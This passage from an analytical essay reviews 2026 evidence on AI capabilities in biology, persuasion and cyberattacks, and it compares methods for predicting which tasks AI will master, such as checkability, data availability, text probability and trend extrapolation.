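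Newer evidence is mixed. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI, found a much larger effect than the trial did. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan as those with only the internet. AISI also said that beginners could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. The results may differ partly because writing a workable plan is only one step towards carrying it out.

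The AI developer Reflection ran a trial in which beginners had five hours to write a plan using one of two models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model helped them materially. The trial supports that conclusion only weakly, because it had few participants, one extreme result and no laboratory work. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

Models also still have trouble with some work that scientists consider routine. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal et al., 2026) gave nine models 149 tasks based on changes that scientists had made to published procedures during real experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2%, and the others scored between 34% and 47%. More than a year earlier, o3 had beaten most virologists on questions that virologists usually get wrong. The two tests use different scoring, so the percentages aren't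 directly comparable, but passing the harder-sounding test doesn't show that an AI has mastered the routine work.

### Better than champion debaters

AI now persuades people better than human experts do, at least in written conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, comparing AI with experts who included world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their own topics, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

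The AI's advantage came mainly from producing more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. The reasons AI wins may therefore have little to do with what makes champion debaters rare, such as years of practice at thinking under pressure.

An AI model seems to have much effect on people's opinions only when it argues for something. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for a side measurably changed people's opinions, while models that answered in their usual way, with whatever political slant they had, did not. Someone who ranks persuaders on a single scale might overlook this difference and expect an AI that beats debating champions to sway people whenever it talks to them.

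This doesn't show that AI is worse than people at influencing opinions indirectly, because a person who answered questions without arguing might have had no effect either. It also doesn't show that open persuasion is harmless. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on people's actions as well as their beliefs.

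There was at least one dated forecast about persuasion, but it was never resolved. In a survey that asked for predictions about 2025, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from "medium" to "high". In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories.

### Cyberattacks came faster than the trends

The same survey provides a clearer test for cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts of 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, with what happened. The best AI score on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, was 35% when the survey was taken. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the actual score was 82%.

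These forecasters were too pessimistic about Cybench, but they were almost exactly right about a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems (a forecast of 40% against a result of 40.7%) and too optimistic about one for fixing software (88% against 80.9%). Epoch AI read the respondents' few dozen explanations and found two likely causes of the Cybench error. Some respondents had focused on how hard they expected the tasks to be instead of extending the trend in scores. Others had thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

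Those remarks about hard tasks are unusually direct evidence that the respondents' sense of difficulty influenced a forecast about a dangerous capability, but it isn't clear whether they meant hard for people or hard for AI.

In 2026, AI cyber capabilities improved faster than even trend-based forecasts had predicted. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* gives models' time horizons on security tasks at an 80% success rate, instead of the 50% METR uses. In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, tested in the spring, did much better than either trend implied.

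AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could handle tasks that take experts about 16 minutes. By a rough calculation, doubling every 4.7 months would have raised this to about 45 minutes by April. Instead, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. A newer version also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, although the network had no active defences and the model started with access to it.

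Human working time was still a somewhat useful guide to how hard tasks were for AI. UK AISI notes that AI fails at some tasks that people finish quickly and easily completes others that people find hard, but longer tasks were generally harder for both people and AI. Forecasts made a larger mistake about the pace of progress.

A trial of people working with AI gave much less cause for alarm. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with access to AI. Hardly anyone completed the more difficult simulated attacks, with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and five points for people with technical backgrounds, but most of the estimated effects weren't statistically significant.

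The trial used models from 2025, which refused requests from half of the people given access to them. By the time the results came out in May 2026, newer models could complete long simulated attacks alone, so the trial was badly out of date as a measure of what AI could do that month.

### Safety limits defined by human skill

AI companies often define a dangerous capability by how much training a person would need to use it. Under the OpenAI framework that the survey used, a model's biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risk was "high" if the model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or help someone with basic training, such as an introductory university course, create a threat.

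A limit like this matters because the danger depends partly on how many people are able to cause harm. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses that number to estimate risk. It considers an AI that helps people plan an attack and also increases by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a dangerous pathogen. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Human difficulty is relevant to this estimate because the added risk depends on how many people AI would enable to do something they couldn't do before.

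But the wording can mislead forecasters. They gave OpenAI only a 30% chance of raising this risk to "high" in 2025, and it did. Epoch AI found that many had argued that AI would struggle to create new kinds of threat. They seem to have been right, but that was only one of two cases, and either was enough for a "high" rating. The chance of meeting at least one can't be lower than the chance of meeting the likelier one, so forecasters who think mainly about the harder-sounding case will tend to guess too low.

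OpenAI's rating also doesn't measure what beginners can do. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 probably met the standard for helping people who have basic training, while the laboratory trial found no significant benefit from slightly older models. Both could be true, because the models differed and the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

"Beginner" is also a vague term. Most participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates, and half studied subjects related to biology. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how much such people could do even without AI. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the trial's organisers, describes settling that disagreement as one of the trial's main benefits.

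Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI will make experts more dangerous before it makes beginners dangerous, and that the effect on experts matters more. An expert already has most of the necessary skill, so needs less help from AI. One forecaster gave the same order in *AI and biological risk*, which estimated that AI was already useful to experts and would become useful to beginners in late 2025. Trials with experts would be harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

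Limits based on a person's skill also don't apply to AI that works without a person. In the laboratory, a beginner has to carry out the model's advice, so their clumsiness or confusion limits what the model can achieve. In a cyberattack, the model can do the work itself. A trial that finds little benefit for beginners could therefore be published just as AI becomes able to do the work without them.

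Companies could once use test scores to rule out danger, because an AI that did worse than experts on questions about laboratory work probably couldn't guide anybody through that work. METR points out that this no longer works because AI now beats experts on most of these tests. A high score can't show that AI is able to provide that guidance. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against the opposite mistake of treating people's lack of laboratory experience as a reliable safeguard.

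### Was the Riemann proof a warning sign?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks human difficulty has misled forecasts of dangerous capabilities. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he calls the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", the one mathematical result that people had named in advance for three decades. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't enough for a weapon, though the same process might soon enrich it further.

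Gary Marcus denies that the proof shows general intelligence, because it depended on Alpöge's guidance and on years of human work on Mathlib.

Yudkowsky and Marcus disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky mainly argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything that can be tested, including improving AI. That could be true of an AI that lacks general intelligence, and it doesn't depend on how hard people found the hypothesis. Marcus's objections are stronger against the argument that AI must be able to do every easier task because the proof was the hardest task of all.

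How much the proof should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was without dangerous AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will become dangerously capable within three years. If the proof was four times as likely if AI is on that path as if it isn't, the estimate should rise to 50%. If an AI good only at mathematics was just as likely to produce the proof, the estimate should stay at 20%. Naming the problem in advance doesn't settle which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

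A warning also has to come before the danger to be useful. By the time of the proof in November 2026, AI had been beating most virologists on their own test for 19 months. It had been finishing day-long security tasks since the spring and had out-argued champion debaters by June. Waiting for AI to solve the hardest problem in mathematics before worrying about these abilities therefore meant worrying too late. The proof could still be an early warning of dangers that haven't appeared yet, such as AI that rapidly improves itself.

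People may also ignore a warning sign that they chose themselves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, experts put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 0.3% and said it would rise fivefold, to 1.5%, if AI matched the top virology team. AI then did so. But when the institute surveyed a different group of forecasters later in 2025, their median estimate was also 0.3%. The two groups answered slightly different questions, so this doesn't prove that anyone ignored the sign.

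The second group's median estimate of the yearly risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. Such a trial measures something much closer to the danger than a mathematical proof does, but it is slow. The original took four people more than a year to organise and run, and cost $1.9 million. Companies released four new leading models while it was under way.

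## What predicts machine difficulty better?

The best simple guide to which tasks AI will master early is how easily a computer can check the result. This guide has fitted some results that came after researchers proposed it, but it doesn't predict when AI will master a task, or which of two equally easy-to-check tasks it will master first. Other methods predict quite accurately which questions an existing model will get wrong, but that is a different problem from predicting what AI will be able to do next.

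### Can a computer check the result?

In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but hardly any time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some claims are much harder to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

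Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training:

1. People agree on what a good answer is.
2. Checking an answer takes seconds.
3. Many answers can go through the check at once.
4. The check closely matches the real quality of the answer.
5. The check can rank answers from better to worse.

The fifth property is easy to underrate. A computer can test a guessed 128-bit encryption key almost instantly, but a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was. Trying all 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys at a billion billion a second would take about ten trillion years. In the essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan mentions thousands of problems that computer scientists have proved "NP-complete". Solutions to these are easy to check, but there are strong mathematical reasons to think no method will ever solve every large case quickly.

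Wei's rule allows for this by covering only tasks that are "possible to solve". This restriction makes the rule hard to refute, because someone can always say that a problem AI hasn't solved may be impossible.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so this evidence can't establish how much ease of checking contributed to AI's success.

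People can also make a task easier to check, for example by writing an answer key or tests for a program. Wei says any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works. Keles, a blogger Wei recommends, is more doubtful about relying on checks in general, because somebody has to decide what to test, and two people would probably write different tests for the same system.

METR's November tests fit Wei's rule, since models could finish a week's worth of programming but couldn't design a useful AI evaluation. Researchers would have to repeat the open-ended tests over several years to find out whether this gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is growing.

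### How much is there to learn from?

Models learn from examples, so they should do best at tasks that people have recorded many examples of. This would explain why AI learned to write essays before it learned to fold laundry, since robots have little recorded experience.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) attributes AI's uneven abilities to a lack of training data about brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. Examples include awareness of one's own thinking, memory of particular events and learning throughout life. The written record of a chess game, for instance, contains every move but not the moment a player realised their plan was failing.

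The amount of existing data can mislead a forecaster, though, because developers can sometimes generate the data they need, as they did by having AlphaGo play against itself. This works best when a program can score the results, so tasks that are easy to check often have plenty of data too, while laundry lacks both the data and an automatic check.

### How probable is the answer?

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the way developers train language models to predict which tasks would be hard for the models. They compare this to predicting an animal's abilities from how it lives. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds a year, has a better memory for places than a related jay that depends less on hidden food.

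Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected models to do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer was probable text. They expected this even for tasks with a fixed rule, where probability shouldn't matter.

One test used a simple cipher that shifts every letter of a sentence by the same number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded the sentence 51% of the time when the correct answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was improbable. The
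size of the shift also mattered. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in online text than a shift of 12, and GPT-4 decoded one sentence correctly when it was shifted by 13 but produced a different sentence when it was shifted by 12. A person decoding by hand would find both shifts equally tedious, so human difficulty gives no reason to expect a difference.

A system can choose a wrong answer because that answer is more common in ordinary text. Suppose the correct sentence matches the coded letters 100 times better than a rival does, but the rival is 1,000 times more common. A system that multiplies the two factors will score the rival ten times higher.

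| GPT-4's task | What varied | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |

McCoy and colleagues chose tasks where they expected GPT-4 to make mistakes, so these gaps are probably larger than in everyday use.

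A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested o1, one of the first models OpenAI trained to reason at length. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. o1 was much more accurate than GPT-4, but the gap between the least and most probable answers was no smaller.

In o1, the effect of task rarity had mostly disappeared. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), although it used far more tokens for the second letters. The effect returned on a harder version of a task. When all the words began with "i", o1 sorted them into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order.

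Text probability can help a user guess which of two similar requests is more likely to go wrong, but it is a poor guide to discoveries. Nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, so the correct answer was very unlike ordinary text.

### Scoring a task on 18 demands

A task can be hard for several reasons at once. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) scores each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online) and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. A nineteenth number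 measures how hard the answer is to guess.

Human working time and text probability are therefore two factors among many. There is no scale for how easy the answer is to check, but ease of checking affects how well developers can train future models more than whether an existing model will succeed.

The method has three steps. First, GPT-4o scores each question on 18 scales, using written descriptions and examples of every level. The researchers did this for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and GPT-4o's scores largely matched those that five people settled on for a sample. Second, a model answers the questions, and the researchers find the level on each scale at which it succeeds half the time. These 18 levels make up the model's ability profile. Third, a separate program learns to predict from a question's scores whether that model will answer it correctly.

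For example, one mid-sized DeepSeek model had ability scores of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question from a school mathematics benchmark scores 2 and 1 on those scales, respectively, and the model answered 90.5% of the benchmark correctly. On a set of hard olympiad problems, where some scores reach 4 or 5, it answered 13.3% correctly.

Accuracy here means how often the program gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 50%. In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, Zhou and colleagues report an average across 15 models of 84% for new questions from familiar tasks, 81% for tasks the program hadn't trained on, and 75% for entire benchmarks it hadn't trained on. A model's average score on a benchmark can't predict which questions it will get right, because it gives every question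 the same chance.

This is good evidence that the method works on unfamiliar written tasks, but it doesn't cover robots, and the researchers had few questions at the highest levels. They also found that models trained to reason at length were better at understanding people's minds, which is close to one of the skills Mineault and colleagues think AI lacks the data to learn. However, most of the benchmarks didn't require that skill.

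The method alone can't predict when AI will reach a milestone. A forecaster could score the task today but would still have to predict when a future model's abilities will be high enough to complete it.

### Hard for a language model or hard for a person?

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, May 2026) used both kinds of difficulty rating on the same questions, though its main aim was to test whether language models could predict their own failures. Twelve models were asked to rate things like the effort each question had taken.

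The models might just have given high effort ratings to obviously hard questions. To test this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rate each question's difficulty twice, once for a typical language model and once for a typical college graduate. They predicted success from these ratings, then measured how much adding the model's own effort rating improved the prediction. Effort should add little if the difficulty rating already contains most of the useful information.

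| Difficulty rating already included | Improvement from effort, standard tasks | Improvement from effort, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| For a language model | 0.0078 | 0.0088 |
| For a college graduate | 0.0201 | 0.0069 |
| Both | 0.0075 | 0.0059 |

(The unit is McFadden's pseudo-R², a measure of how well a statistical model fits, on which 0 means no improvement.)

On the standard tasks, effort added much less predictive power once the rating for a language model was included. Adding the graduate rating made almost no further difference. This suggests that judging difficulty for a machine works better than judging it for a person, at least on standard tasks. On the hard tasks, the two ratings did about equally well.

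The evidence is indirect because the study didn't report a direct comparison of how well the two ratings predict machine difficulty. The same AI produced both ratings, so the graduate ratings may not match how graduates would perform.

### Extending each task's own trend

A simpler method is to assume that scores on a task will keep rising at the same rate as in the past, without considering what makes the task difficult. Because scores can't exceed 100%, forecasters often extend the trend in the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of the score p itself.

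This choice strongly affects forecasts for the ARC-AGI-3 games. The best standard score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 30.2% in July, and extending those two points gives very different results depending on the choice.

| 2026 | Extending the percentage | Extending the log odds | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 45% | 80% | 62.7% |
| December | 67% | 99% | 81.2% |

Both versions correctly predicted large gains, and the actual scores fell between their predictions. But a forecaster using only the spring results would have predicted no progress, because newer models were scoring no higher than the March model. The same method would have predicted AI's success on the first ARC test several decades later than it happened.

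A trend in scores is most useful once AI can do part of a task, and less useful when scores are near zero, which is when people are most tempted to say that AI can't do something. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that many such claims had quickly proved wrong, and that AI had matched people on many new benchmarks much sooner than expected. An open problem in mathematics may offer no trend, since an almost correct proof doesn't count as a solution.

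Trends can also speed up. In 2026, AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks improved faster than the UK AI Security Institute's trend lines had implied.

### Six milestones compared

The table applies these methods to four milestones that AI has reached and two that it hasn't. "Easy" means that the method gives a reason to expect AI to succeed early, and "hard" means a reason to expect a long wait. The last column shows where the four methods other than human difficulty disagree. The table omits the 18 scales because they require a scored task and a particular model.

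| Milestone | Human difficulty | Checking | Data | Text probability | Own trend | Disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good school history essay (2023) | medium | hard | easy | easy | unclear | yes |
| Olympiad gold (2025) | hard | easy | easy | unclear | easy after the 2024 silver | no |
| ARC-AGI-3 games at human efficiency (September 2026) | easy | easy | hard | hard | hard in spring, easy by July | yes |
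| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | hard | easy | unclear | hard | none | yes |
| A family's laundry without help (not yet) | easy | hard | hard | doesn't apply | unclear | no |
| A useful new AI evaluation (not yet) | hard | hard | unclear | unclear | none | no |

Checkability fits five of the six milestones. It fails on the history essay, because no program can reliably tell a good essay from a bad one, but the internet has many essays to learn from. This suggests that AI can master a task early if it has either plenty of examples or a quick and reliable check. This rule fits all six milestones, but they helped to suggest it.

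### Which methods worked in advance?

Someone who chooses a predictor after seeing the results can easily find one that fits. Suppose a useless predictor has a 50% chance of being right about each of six milestones. It has an 11% chance (7/64) of getting at least five right. If a forecaster tries five independent predictors like this, the chance that at least one does this well is 1 − (57/64)⁵, or 44%.

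Forecasts made before the results are better evidence. Wei's essay was out by July 2025, the month AI won olympiad gold, so it gets little credit for that result, but it came before both the ARC-AGI-3 games and the Riemann proof. Wei predicted that AI would solve any solvable problem with all five properties "in the next few years". The games fit this prediction well. It doesn't quite cover the Riemann hypothesis, because a checker can only pass or fail a finished proof.

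Both successes also fit other theories. Ege Erdil's evolutionary argument from 2024 implied that AI would master abstract mathematics before manual work. A better test is a task for which the two theories make different predictions. Sprinting should be hard for machines according to the evolutionary argument, but easier according to the checkability theory, because a stopwatch can score it. The robot that outran Usain Bolt supports the checkability theory, but it is only one case, and powerful motors are another explanation.

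Checkability can't explain why AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 but hasn't settled P versus NP, because Lean could check a proof of either by the same rules.

The idea that practice makes tasks easy for AI has a longer track record. It was probably partly why researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to master poker and Angry Birds soon. They were right about poker but too optimistic about Angry Birds, even though a program can practice that game as often as its developers like.

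McCoy and colleagues made their predictions before running their experiments, and one of the two main effects stayed strong in a new type of model. Zhou and colleagues tested their method on benchmarks they had held back. Both approaches passed fair tests, but the tests were about which mistakes existing models would make.

In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), researchers who disagree about AI's long-term future agreed that AI would probably reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028. They also expected it to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, unless a much stronger form of general AI arrived first. The benchmark prediction looks likely to come true early, but nobody can judge the other one until the end of the decade.

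### Does anyone need to predict this?

Narayanan thinks that no rule can predict which abilities AI will gain next, and that society can manage without one. Even a breakthrough spreads slowly, which gives people time to react. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, yet policymakers are only now reacting. Narayanan would rather policymakers prepare for technology that is clearly coming than guess at future breakthroughs.

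This follows from the broader view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect how fast society changes to depend more on people and organisations than on progress in AI capabilities.

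The argument is strongest for uses that need new equipment, laws and habits. A hospital, for example, can't reorganise itself around a new model in a month. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because a criminal can use a new model without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Updating old computer systems can take years, so defenders need to know in advance which attacks are becoming feasible.

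Preparing for technology that is clearly on its way also requires forecasting what machines can learn to do. Narayanan makes such a judgement when he says there was little reason to doubt that self-driving cars would eventually work. People choosing a career or planning a training programme have to make similar judgements, often years before the technology is ready.

Kapoor and colleagues partly accept this. They founded a research organisation in November 2026 because they think adapting to AI will require evidence about its progress, including whether AI might improve itself. So they disagree with forecasters mostly about how far ahead people can predict from such evidence.
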